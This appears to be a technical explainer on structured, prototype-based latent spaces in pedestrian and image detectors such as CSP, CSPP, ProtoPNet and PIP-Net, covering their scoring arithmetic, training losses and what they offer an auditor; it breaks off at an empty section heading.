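# Structured latent spaces in object detectors, and whether they make auditing easier

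## What an object detector computes and what an audit of it checks

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Automated vehicles need one to find pedestrians, and the same kind of network can find cars, traffic signs or almost anything else that people have labelled with enough training boxes. Between the image and the boxes, the network computes a grid of feature vectors, which lie in its latent space. The regions of this space usually have no meaning chosen in advance, but a small line of research trains detectors so that certain places in it have a stated meaning, such as "centre of a pedestrian" or "head". Such a structured latent space often contains prototypes, which are learned reference vectors; closeness to one counts as evidence for a class, a part or an object centre. Researchers hope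 this structure will make the finished detector easier to audit. Whether it does depends on what a detector computes and what the audit has to establish.

### From a street image to a list of boxes

*Adapted Center and Scale Prediction* (2020) lists the size of the data at each stage of CSP, a detector that Wei Liu and Shengcai Liao proposed in *Center and Scale Prediction* (2019). CSP's backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, is a standard image network, ResNet-50. From a car-camera photograph 1,024 pixels high and 2,048 wide, the format of the CityPersons pedestrian dataset, the backbone produces four maps. The finest has 256 × 512 positions with 256 numbers at each, and the two coarsest have 64 × 128 positions with 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. Fine maps preserve location, while coarse ones carry more information about what kind of thing is present. CSP enlarges the last three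 maps to a common 256 × 512 grid, stacks them, and compresses the stack to 256 numbers per position.

That leaves 131,072 latent vectors, one for every patch of 4 × 4 pixels. The region of pixels that can influence a vector, called its receptive field, is much larger than its own patch. *Face Detection with the Faster R-CNN* (2016) reports that in VGG16, an older backbone, neighbouring vectors lie 16 pixels apart, but each depends on a window of 228 × 228 pixels, about 200 times the area of its own cell. So a vector located on a pedestrian's coat may also encode the kerb, a shadow and the car parked behind. An auditor who learns that a position matched "pedestrian" can't yet conclude that the pedestrian's own pixels produced the match.

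Small output layers called heads turn the vectors into boxes. In CSP, the centre head gives each position a confidence that a pedestrian's centre lies there, the scale head predicts the pedestrian's height, and the offset head restores the precision lost on the coarse grid. If a pedestrian's centre is in pixel column 1,031, its position on the 4-pixel grid is 257.75. The centre head should therefore respond in column 257, and the offset head should add a quarter of a cell to that column's midpoint, 257.5. If the scale head predicts a height of 120 pixels, the box is about 49 pixels wide, because on CityPersons CSP sets the width to 0.41 times the height.

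Several neighbouring positions usually respond to the same person, which produces nearly identical boxes. Detectors usually remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the boxes that remain. This step involves no learning, but it can cause errors, such as deleting a correct box when two people stand close together.

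CSP is a centre-based detector: it predicts which positions are object centres and how large the object at each one is. An anchor-based detector starts from preset boxes, called anchors, at every position, and predicts whether each one holds an object and how its edges should move. *Faster R-CNN* (2015), the best-known example, uses nine anchors per position, in three sizes and three shapes, or roughly 21,600 on a typical map. *Objects as Points* (2019) applies the centre-based idea to objects in general and does not need non-maximum suppression. In both designs, each prediction starts from the vector at one position. In *Faster R-CNN*, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the vector at an anchor's centre is used to predict both the object-or-background label and the first version of the box. The centre-based design is more convenient for an audit because each pedestrian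 box can be traced to a latent vector used to predict only that box, whereas in *Faster R-CNN* each vector is used to make separate predictions for nine anchors.

### Matches, misses and two accuracy scores

An evaluator scores a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree: it is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For example, the true box around a pedestrian might be 41 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same size, but 10 pixels too far to the right, shares 3,100 of the 5,100 pixels that the two boxes cover, which gives an IoU of 0.61. This counts as a match at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 0.34, and the error counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false positive.

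A detector can recognise a pedestrian and still be scored as missing them because the box is the wrong size. CSP fixes the ratio of a box's width to its height, so if a perfectly centred box is too short, its IoU is the square of the ratio between its height and the true height. The box therefore fails once its height drops below about 71% of the true one. In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster point out such cases in their own pedestrian detector, where the latent vector resembles a pedestrian centre closely enough but the person is counted as undetected because of the box's size. An auditor looking for recognition failures has to separate out these cases first.

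For pedestrians the usual score is the log-average miss rate (LAMR), where lower is better. Lowering the confidence threshold lets more boxes through, so the detector misses fewer people and produces more false positives. The evaluator notes the miss rate MR at nine levels of false positives per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and takes the geometric mean:

$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f} \ln \text{MR}(f)\right)$$

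A geometric mean gives more weight to very low values than an ordinary average does (the geometric mean of 4% and 16% is 8%, while their ordinary average is 10%). Benchmarks usually restrict the count to a "reasonable" subset, which on CityPersons means people taller than 50 pixels and at most 35% hidden. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) lists 11.0% for CSP on that subset and 8.7% for the best detector in its comparison.

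Detectors of many classes have a different score, mean average precision (mAP), where higher is better. For each class, the evaluator ranks all boxes by confidence, then tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far) down the list. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If an image set contains two bicycles and the ranked boxes are correct, incorrect and correct, precision is 1 at the first bicycle and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. The mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. Many benchmarks repeat the calculation at stricter IoU thresholds, up to 0.95, and average the results.

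Both scores treat every object within a class alike. Feifel objects to this for driving, where a person crossing just ahead matters more than one on a distant bench. He therefore computes a separate miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres, his estimate of the braking distance at 30 km/h. This miss rate is better suited to driving, but it doesn't explain why the detector misses a pedestrian. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that people demand interpretability in such cases, when predictions and correct labels together aren't enough to establish what they need to know about a model.

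### Why an ordinary latent space is hard to read

The obvious place to look for reasons is the latent vector behind a box. It consists of 256 numbers, none of which has a name. Training adjusts them only so that the heads produce the right boxes, and this leaves a great deal open. CSP's centre head computes a confidence

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

from the latent vector z, where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Moving z in any direction perpendicular to w leaves s unchanged, and in a space of 256 dimensions there are 255 independent directions of that kind. The other heads pin down a few of them. For the rest, two vectors with the same confidence can lie very far apart.

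Distance in such a space is therefore an unreliable guide to what the detector treats as alike. Feifel likewise objects that the usual classification loss permits larger distances between two members of a class than between members of different classes, so a pedestrian could in principle lie nearer to a lamp post than to another pedestrian. In practice neighbours often do resemble each other, which is why people look up nearest neighbours in trained networks. Feifel adds that a detector trained only to predict a person's centre must make some implicit use of heads, legs and other parts, but that nobody can infer which ones.

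Some researchers have tried to make the latent space readable by changing the detector's architecture or training loss so that vectors of one kind lie near a reference point and others lie far from it. The detector then computes its output from distances to that point. Other researchers leave the trained network unchanged, collect its latent vectors from many images, and search for groups or directions that correspond to something people can name. Methods such as Grad-CAM, D-RISE and ODAM produce heat maps of the pixels that mattered most for one output, but they don't describe the latent space.

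Surveys tend to divide this field in two. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates "active" methods, which are part of the model's design, from "passive" ones, which explain an existing model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between self-interpretable networks, which produce an explanation along with each prediction, and post-hoc methods, which need a separate explainer. This puts fitted structure and heat maps in the same category, which is awkward for an auditor. A heat map concerns one detection in one image, whereas a set of fitted prototypes is a claim about the model's behaviour across all images and can be tested on images that weren't used in the fitting.

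### Transparency and post-hoc interpretability

The division between transparency and post-hoc interpretability comes largely from Lipton. He uses "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works. Post-hoc interpretability refers more loosely to whatever else can be learned from the model, through verbal explanations, visualisations or similar examples, which need not reveal the mechanism. Lipton doesn't regard the boundary as absolute. He sees an advantage in interpreting a model after the fact, because this can be done without reducing its accuracy, but a plausible explanation may be wrong. He sees a further weakness in heat maps, which hold only locally and may change greatly when a single pixel is moved.

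He splits transparency into three levels, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses to sort models:

- Simulatability: a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it converges to a unique solution.

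A detector with a ResNet-50 backbone has more than twenty million weights, so it is not simulatable, with or without prototypes. Prototypes also don't make the training of deep networks any better understood. Built-in structure can only make the detector partly decomposable, in the steps between the latent vectors and the boxes. Feifel and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, where the backbone does most of the computation and remains as hard to interpret as before.

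Prototypes also show why the distinction matters. Lipton gives "This tumour looks a lot like these other tumours" as one example of a post-hoc explanation, because somebody looks up the similar cases after the model has made its prediction by other means. If the model computes its score from the similarity, nearly the same sentence describes part of the mechanism. But that similarity is between vectors, and the large receptive field is a good reason not to assume that a person would see the same similarity in the images.

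Lipton advises anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to settle on a definition, state an objective and show evidence that the method achieves it. A claim that a model is easier to audit needs the same three things.

### Four audit tasks

An audit is an examination of a trained detector by somebody who wants to know more than its score. It comes down to four tasks:

1. Trace a requirement to the component that should meet it.
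2. Say why the detector made a given detection.
3. Find the common cause of a group of errors, shortcuts included. A shortcut is a feature, such as a typical background, that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the object.
4. Flag inputs that are unlike the training data.

Tracing comes from safety engineering, where some software standards call for developers to connect every requirement to the code that fulfils it. This doesn't work for a detector because, as Feifel and colleagues note, the source code mainly fixes the architecture and the training procedure, while the features used to detect pedestrians are in the learned parameters. No line of code corresponds to "recognise a partly hidden child", and in an ordinary detector no identifiable group of weights does either.

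Explaining a detection is hard because the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it correctly identifies what the output depended on. An auditor can establish this only by changing the supposed cause and observing the output. A heat map or a similar training image is always available, but neither is enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

An audit probably gains most from looking for common causes of errors. Feifel shows a street scene in which adding some salt-and-pepper noise makes a strong pedestrian detector miss the person directly in front of the car. A test score counts this as one more miss, but the auditor wants to know what it has in common with other misses and whether one repair would fix them all. Shortcuts are worse, because they may cause no errors in the test. Lipton recounts a medical case, from work by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model rated pneumonia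 patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment, but acting on it would have been dangerous. A detector that relies on zebra crossings to find pedestrians would likewise do well on test images from the same streets as its training images.

Unlike the other checks, flagging unfamiliar inputs has to happen while the detector is running. A confidence score is a poor substitute for it, because the head computes a score for any vector, including vectors from kinds of scenes absent from training. Ji and colleagues list anomaly detection among the uses of interpretability, along with debugging and detecting errors and bias.

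An auditor can do all four of these tasks without a structured latent space, by breaking down an ordinary detector's errors by distance, lighting or degree of occlusion, drawing heat maps, looking up nearest neighbours and fitting prototypes after training. The question is whether the structure helps the auditor do any of them better. A fair comparison needs two detectors with the same backbone, the same training data and similar accuracy, and an auditor with good tools for both. Feifel insists on such paired baselines when comparing accuracy, because otherwise nobody can tell which change produced the improvement. The same reasoning applies to audits, where the results to compare would be requirements tested, causes confirmed, shortcuts found and unfamiliar inputs caught.

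## How distance to a prototype becomes a score

Feifel and colleagues' pedestrian detector takes its prototypes from ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). ProtoPNet identifies the species of a bird in a photograph but doesn't output boxes, so findings about it don't automatically apply to detectors. But detectors can use almost the same arithmetic, and the main doubts about prototypes are easier to explain with a classifier because it is simpler.

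### From patches to a class score

Chen and colleagues crop each photograph to the bird and resize it to 224 × 224 pixels. A standard backbone with two small extra layers turns the crop into a 7 × 7 grid of latent vectors, each containing 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues call the vector at one grid position a patch, because they take it to describe one patch of the image.

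The network also has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. Each prototype has as many numbers as a patch vector, and training adjusts them like any other parameters. The network then computes the class scores in four steps:

1. It measures the squared distance between each prototype and all 49 patch vectors.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity, which gives a 7 × 7 prototype map.
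3. It keeps only the highest similarity in each map.
4. For each species, it multiplies the 2,000 remaining similarities by learned weights and adds them up.

In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match to a prototype of that species' head had a similarity of 3.954, while the best match to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow head had 1.447. In another photograph, a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to its species' head prototype and 4.392 to its wing prototype. With weights of 1, those two similarities would add 10.89 to the species' score.

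The third step discards information that a detector needs. The highest similarity shows that a matching head is somewhere in the image, but not where it is or how many there are. Feifel and colleagues therefore skip this step and use the prototype map at every position.

### The similarity function

ProtoPNet computes similarity from the squared distance, as log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. Feifel and colleagues use the distance itself:

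$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+0.0001}, \qquad d = \|z-p\|$$

Here z is a latent vector and p a prototype. With natural logarithms, and the same small constant in both versions, the values are:

| Distance d | Similarity from d | Similarity from d² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 | 9.21 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The constant prevents division by zero and limits the similarity to 9.21. As the distance grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the similarity approaches 0. Most of this drop happens close to the prototype, so in the detector's version a single match at distance 0.1 has a higher similarity than three matches at distance 1 combined. Squaring the distance makes the curve steeper, so similarity values from the two models are not directly comparable.

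The similarity function never quite reaches zero. Each latent vector in the pedestrian detector has 256 numbers between 0 and 1, so two vectors can be at most 16 apart, and even at that distance the similarity is 0.06. Similarity always falls as distance rises, which is useful to an auditor because a rule that accepts only similarities above 1.10 accepts exactly the vectors within about 0.5 of the prototype.

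### How training shapes the space

A small distance is informative only if training has arranged the latent space accordingly. Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages.

In the first stage they adjust the backbone and the prototypes together while keeping the final layer fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. In the sparrow photograph, the match to the Brewer's sparrow head would therefore take about 0.72 points off the score for clay-coloured sparrow. To the usual classification loss they add a cluster loss and a separation loss:

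$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in Z_i}\|z-p\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{separation}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in Z_i}\|z-p\|^2$$

Zᵢ is the set of 49 patch vectors of training image i, and the set with the subscript yᵢ contains the ten prototypes of that image's species. The cluster loss is small when every image has a patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation loss has a minus sign, so it is small when the closest prototype of any other species is far from the image's patches.

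Because the cluster loss uses minima, one patch near one prototype is enough to satisfy it, and it doesn't constrain the other 48 patches or the other nine prototypes. It also doesn't refer to body parts such as heads or wings. Chen and colleagues train only with species labels, so whether a prototype comes to represent a body part depends on which patches happen to help with classification.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species, so every prototype has a source photograph. To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its map to the size of that photograph and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. The vector's receptive field can extend well beyond this rectangle. Some prototypes come from the background. Chen and colleagues find most of these by checking whether the nearest training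 patches come from several species, and remove them.

Moving the prototypes can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives projection if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species leads by at least

$$2m\,\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far they may move. For ten prototypes the required lead is between 13.9 and 16.2 points, or roughly 1.5 points per prototype. Closer decisions have no such guarantee. The proof also assumes that prototypes have no weight for other species, which isn't true of the −0.5 used in the first stage.

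In the third stage, Chen and colleagues freeze everything except the final layer and refit its weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights for other species towards zero. The penalty is meant to prevent reasoning of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B", but it doesn't always work. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained ProtoPNet and couldn't reach the intended sparsity from a starting weight of −0.5. When they started from 0 instead, the refitted layer still had about one negative weight for every four positive ones on the bird data. Reading such a score as a simple sum of resemblances misses the part that comes from negative weights.

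### When distance and dot product agree

Like CSP's centre head, an ordinary classifier computes its score from w · z + b, a dot product plus a constant. Expanding the squared distance shows how close this is to a comparison with a prototype:

$$\|z-p\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot p + \|p\|^2$$

If all latent vectors have the same length and all prototypes have the same length, the first and last terms are constant. The distance then depends only on the dot product, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest dot product. For vectors of length 1, a distance below 0.5 is equivalent to a dot product above 0.875. A head with one prototype is then an ordinary linear classifier with the prototype as its weight vector.

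*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) shows that classifiers with one prototype per class are linear when they turn negative squared distances into class probabilities. For a given image, the squared length of z is the same for every class, so it cancels out and leaves each class with weights 2p and bias −p · p. This holds even if the prototypes differ in length. ProtoPNet doesn't reduce to this form, because it adds up logarithms of distances to ten prototypes per species, each of which may match a different patch.

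A pedestrian detector compares the vector z at many positions with the same prototype p. The length of z varies between positions and doesn't cancel, so distance and dot product can rank positions in opposite orders. Take p = (1, 0). The point (5, 5) has a dot product of 5 with p, while p has a dot product of only 1 with itself, so a linear head scores (5, 5) higher. Scoring by distance reverses the order, because (5, 5) is 6.4 away and has a similarity of 0.15, while p is at distance 0 and has the maximum similarity of 9.21.

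The numbers in the pedestrian detector's latent vectors can't exceed 1, so a point like (5, 5) can't occur there, but a smaller mismatch between dot product and distance is still possible. For example, the point (1, 1) is 0.71 away from the prototype (0.5, 0.5), yet its dot product with the prototype is 1, twice the prototype's dot product with itself.

The two heads also accept regions of different shapes. A linear head with a confidence threshold accepts every vector on one side of a flat boundary, and its confidence keeps rising as a vector moves further in the direction of w. A head that uses the distance to one prototype accepts the vectors inside a ball around that prototype.

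### The objection from neural collapse

Even where the two kinds of head could behave differently, ordinary training may bring them together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 ordinary image classifiers on seven datasets, using three common architectures. They continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, and took the networks with the lowest test error. As training went on, the vectors just before the final layer moved towards a very regular arrangement, which they call neural collapse:

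- The vectors of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
- Each class's weight vector in the final layer lines up with that class's mean.
- The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

Papyan and colleagues found that the share of decisions on test images that differed from the nearest-mean rule shrank towards zero. They also proved that, for the best linear classifier on such vectors, the rule follows from the first two properties. The proof uses the expansion of the squared distance given above. Because the means are equally long, the mean with the largest dot product is also the nearest.

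If an ordinary classifier already gathers each class around its mean and chooses the nearest mean, an auditor can get prototypes by averaging each class's latent vectors after training, without changing the model or risking its accuracy. This weakens the case for building prototypes into the model.

The objection is weaker for real models than for an ideal, fully collapsed one. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse is gradual, beginning before training error reaches zero and continuing afterwards, so a given network may have collapsed to any degree. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) adds that standard training doesn't enforce collapse in practice. Collapse on training images also need not carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which stronger collapse on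 the training data accompanied worse test results. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy improved slightly in most of their networks during the late phase of training, but on ImageNet, the largest dataset, it fell for two of the three architectures.

Detectors are also further from the conditions under which the effect is best documented. Papyan and colleagues used the same number of training images for every class, but a CSP map of a street with ten pedestrians has about 13,000 background positions for each pedestrian centre. "Background" also covers road, sky, trees and parked cars, so there is little reason to expect its features to gather around one mean.

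Complete collapse would be bad for an audit. If every pedestrian had the same latent vector, an auditor could not use the latent space to find out whether the detector's misses involve children, cyclists or people half hidden by cars.

### What an explicit prototype can add

With an explicit prototype, developers can include closeness to it in the loss and measure it throughout training, but training for closeness doesn't guarantee it. Schlinge and colleagues measured ProtoPNet's trained latent space and found that both the prototypes and the patch vectors nearest to them were poorly separated, despite the cluster and separation losses. They suspect that the backbone mostly encoded general shapes and colours. Their training set-up differed from that of Chen and colleagues, so the separation may be better in a model trained as originally intended.

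*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) offers a related explanation for duplicate prototypes. Many later models add a mild penalty to keep prototypes different, but the classification loss outweighs it, so several prototypes end up on the same region of the image, the most informative one. An auditor who sees ten prototypes for a class should therefore check how many are distinct.

In ProtoPNet, projection replaces each prototype with the vector of a real training patch, so the network calculates its score from the same patch that an auditor sees. An auditor of an ordinary classifier can also compute a class mean and look up the nearest training patch. But unless the class's features have collapsed to their mean, that patch may lie some way from it, and the classifier's weights may point in a different direction from both. Projection therefore makes a score easier to trace, although later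 tests of prototype explanations show that a person may still misjudge which property of the patch matters.

A model could use the ball around a prototype to reject inputs that are far from everything it has learned. ProtoPNet doesn't do this. Its last operation turns the 200 class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so some species always gets the highest probability, even if every similarity is close to zero. An auditor could add a distance limit to ProtoPNet, or to an ordinary classifier by measuring distance to class means. With prototypes, the similarities already fall with distance, so the limit can apply to quantities the model already uses.

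### Free, patch-tied, class-assigned and part prototypes

A free prototype can lie anywhere in the latent space and need not correspond to any image. A patch-tied prototype is the latent vector of a training patch, as in ProtoPNet after projection. Patch-tied prototypes are easier to inspect, but a free prototype can lie in the middle of a cluster, where it may represent the members better than any single example does.

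A class-assigned prototype counts as evidence for one class, and the training losses pull it only towards images of that class. Other models share prototypes between classes. ProtoPool, one of the three models that Schlinge and colleagues compare, draws the prototypes for each class from a common pool, and needs only 205 for the bird data, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000. Class assignment is of little use in a pedestrian detector, which has only one class of object, so Feifel and colleagues tie their prototypes to pedestrian centres instead.

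A part prototype stands for a piece of an object, such as a head or a wing. Kinds of prototype can overlap. For example, after projection, a ProtoPNet prototype is tied to an image patch, assigned to a class, and meant to represent a part. The first two properties are certain because projection ties the prototype to a patch and the final layer's starting weights assign it to a class. Developers can only hope that training makes it represent a part, unless they supply part labels, as they do for concept vectors.

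*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, uses a toy set of clip-art pictures to show how a prototype can lack a single meaning for a person. One class contains every picture with a sun or a dog, and the other contains the rest. People would expect one prototype for suns and another for dogs. But the usual losses reward images of the same class for having the same prototypes, so a model can place suns and dogs close together and represent both with one prototype, while still classifying the pictures correctly.

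### Sparse scoring and abstention in PIP-Net

PIP-Net, another image classifier, avoids this by learning its prototypes before it learns the classes. Its backbone outputs a grid of latent vectors, each with 768 or 2,048 numbers depending on the architecture, and the model rescales each vector so that its numbers add up to 1. Each number then gives the degree to which the corresponding image patch belongs to one prototype, so the model has no separate prototype vectors.

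In the first phase of training, Nauta and colleagues make two altered versions of every image, using changes that a person would consider unimportant, such as a change of colour. An alignment loss, −log(z′ · z″), compares the two versions' vectors for the same patch. If both vectors put their full weight on the same prototype, the dot product is 1 and the loss is 0. If both split their weight evenly between the same two prototypes, the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the vectors are identical. The loss therefore encourages the model to assign a patch to the same single prototype in both versions. Assigning every patch of every image to one prototype would also minimise this loss, so a second loss penalises any prototype that is absent from a whole batch of images.

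PIP-Net introduces the classes in the second phase. It multiplies each prototype's highest value in the image by a non-negative weight for the class, then adds the results. If prototypes 1 and 6 have values of 0.9 and 1.0, and their weights for a species are 2 and 3, the species gets 1.8 + 3.0 = 4.8 points. No prototype can lower a class's score, so an auditor can read the result as a scoring sheet.

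During training, Nauta and colleagues replace each class score x with log(x² + 1). This keeps a score of zero at zero and reduces the benefit of large scores, so training drives unneeded weights to zero. In their bird model, more than 99% of the weights are zero. The model uses 495 prototypes, and on average about four support the predicted species in an image.

These small numbers depend partly on the counting method. Schlinge and colleagues trained PIP-Net with a coarser grid and counted every prototype whose value exceeded a tenth of the highest value in the image. They found about 68 active prototypes per bird photograph, compared with 1,348 for ProtoPNet by the same count, so PIP-Net is still far easier to check by hand.

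Because evidence can only add to a class's score, an image without relevant prototypes scores close to zero for every class, and PIP-Net can abstain. Nauta and colleagues tested this on a model trained to recognise breeds of cats and dogs. With score thresholds set to accept 95% of pet photographs, the model wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs, presumably because birds share more patches with cats and dogs than cars do.

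The values at each position must add up to 1, so even a completely unfamiliar patch is assigned to some prototypes. The model abstains if those prototypes carry no weight for any class, or if the patch is spread so thinly over many prototypes that none has a noticeable value. This form of abstention doesn't depend on whether the patch lies within a set distance of a prototype. An unfamiliar object that strongly matches a relevant prototype will still add to a class's score.

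Abstention would also mean something different in a detector than in an image classifier. When a classifier gives no points to any class, that indicates an unusual picture. A detector gives low scores to most positions in every image, because most positions contain no object centre. If an unfamiliar vehicle on the road receives the same low scores as the empty asphalt around it, the detector has correctly avoided assigning the vehicle to a known class but has still failed to detect it.

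## A pedestrian detector built from centres, scales and prototypes

CSP, the detector to which Feifel and colleagues later added prototypes, is trained to give a high score to the few positions in an image that contain a pedestrian's centre and a low score to the rest. *Center and Scale Prediction* compares this approach to older algorithms that scan an image for corners or blobs.

### How CSP learns centres and heights

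The annotators of CityPersons and Caltech, a similar dataset, marked each pedestrian with a line along the body. Software turned each line into a box with the fixed proportions that CSP relies on. The centre of the box is usually well aligned with the person's centre, and its height determines its width.

CSP's target for the centre head is a map with a 1 at each position that contains a pedestrian's centre and a 0 everywhere else. During training on CityPersons the images are 640 × 1,280 pixels, which gives 51,200 positions. An image with five pedestrians therefore has five ones and 51,195 zeros, and a detector that always predicted "no centre" would be right almost everywhere. The loss compensates for this imbalance with two factors:

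$$L_{\text{center}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,(1-\hat{p}_{ij})^{2}\,\log \hat{p}_{ij}$$

K is the number of pedestrians. At a pedestrian's centre, p̂ is the detector's confidence and α is 1. Everywhere else, p̂ is 1 minus the confidence, and α is (1 − M)⁴. M is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at a pedestrian's centre and falls towards 0 with distance, more slowly for larger boxes.

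Because of the squared factor, correct, confident predictions add almost nothing to the loss. With α close to 1, a background position with a confidence of 0.01 adds about 0.000001 to the sum, while one with a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.87. If all 51,195 background positions had a confidence of 0.01, they would add only 0.05 in total.

The factor α reduces the penalty for responses close to a true centre, because the exact centre of a person is hard to define. Where M is 0.5, the penalty for a false response is a sixteenth of the full amount, and where M is 0.9, it is a ten-thousandth. Training therefore does little to suppress high confidence right beside a centre, which helps explain why several neighbouring positions respond to the same person.

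The scale head learns to predict the logarithm of the pedestrian's height. It is also trained on positions within two cells of the centre, so a detection at a neighbouring position can still produce a reasonable box. CSP trains this head with the smooth L1 loss, which is half the squared error for errors below 1 and grows linearly for larger ones. Because the target is a logarithm, overestimating the height by 10% gives the same loss for a pedestrian 50 pixels high as for one 400 pixels high.

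CSP measures the target for the offset head from the cell's edge, so a centre at column 257.75 has an offset of 0.75, while Feifel measures it from the cell's midpoint. The full loss, with weights that CSP's developers chose by experiment, is

$$L = 0.01\,L_{\text{center}} + L_{\text{scale}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{offset}}$$

The developers tested several of these choices on Caltech. Predicting the centre of the body gave an LAMR of 4.62%, compared with 6.52% for its lowest point and 7.75% for its highest. They suggest that the centre is easier to learn because the whole body is easier to take in from there. Predicting width as well as height didn't help, giving 4.73%. CSP needs both width and height for faces, whose proportions vary more.

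The offset head matters more when the grid is coarse or the IoU threshold is strict. Each cell in this table gives the LAMR without and then with the offset head:

| Pixels between neighbouring positions | IoU threshold 0.5 | IoU threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.62% → 4.54% | 36.47% → 28.80% |
| 8 | 7.00% → 6.08% | 54.25% → 32.93% |
| 16 | 20.27% → 7.41% | 75.17% → 33.87% |

CSP also transferred fairly well to new streets. After training only on CityPersons, it had an LAMR of 11.9% on Caltech, compared with 17.8% for ALFNet, an anchor-based detector. On CityPersons, their LAMRs differed by only one percentage point.

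### From latent vector to centre map

Feifel and colleagues call their detector CSPP, for center, scale and prototype prediction. It has no offset head, and it replaces CSP's centre head with a comparison to prototypes. It computes the centre map in six steps:

1. Like CSP, it joins the last three feature maps of a ResNet-50 backbone on a common grid, after rescaling the vectors so that the three maps are comparable. This gives 768 numbers per position.
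2. Further layers reduce each vector to 256 numbers, and a sigmoid function squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. These are the latent vectors.
3. CSPP measures the distance from each latent vector to each prototype. Feifel and colleagues built one version with a single prototype and another with four, and call these numbers arbitrary.
4. It converts each distance into a similarity with the logarithmic formula, which gives one prototype map per prototype.
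5. It standardises each prototype map by batch normalisation.
6. It adds up the standardised similarities with learned weights and applies another sigmoid, which gives the centre map.

Batch normalisation subtracts a quantity's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It usually then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, but CSPP omits both. For one position, the calculation from the similarities s to the confidence c is

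$$\hat{s}_k=\frac{s_k-\mu_k}{\sqrt{v_k+\epsilon}},\qquad c=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k} a_k\,\hat{s}_k\Big)$$

where μ and v are the mean and variance of the similarities to prototype k in the training data, ε is a tiny constant, and the a's are the learned weights. A similarity therefore counts according to how unusual it is for that prototype. Feifel and colleagues want the boundary between pedestrian and background to come from training statistics in this way, although they still set the final confidence threshold, 0.1, by hand.

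The weighted sum has no bias (a learned constant), so a position with average similarity to every prototype has a sum of 0 and a confidence of 0.5. Nearly all positions are background, so the average mostly reflects background, yet most background positions need a confidence below 0.1, which requires a sum below about −2.2. If a patch of road is a tenth of a standard deviation below average for all four prototypes, for example, equal weights would have to be greater than 5.5. With weights that large, confidence rises so steeply that a position a tenth of a standard deviation above average for all four already reaches 0.9. Feifel includes a bias in a later version of the detector, which removes this constraint on the weights.

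The main benefit for an auditor is that the prototypes' contributions add up exactly to the number that determines the confidence. With one prototype and a positive weight, a confidence of 0.1 corresponds to a single critical distance, and CSPP accepts every vector closer than that. With four prototypes there is no single critical distance, because moderate similarity to several prototypes can replace high similarity to one. An auditor should also check the signs of the weights, because Feifel and colleagues describe no constraint that keeps them positive, and a negative weight would make closeness to that prototype lower the confidence.

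The version with one prototype has only 257 learned parameters between the latent vector and the centre confidence, 256 for the prototype and one weight. CSP's ordinary centre head has the same number, 256 weights and a bias. The version with four prototypes has 1,028.

### The four-term loss

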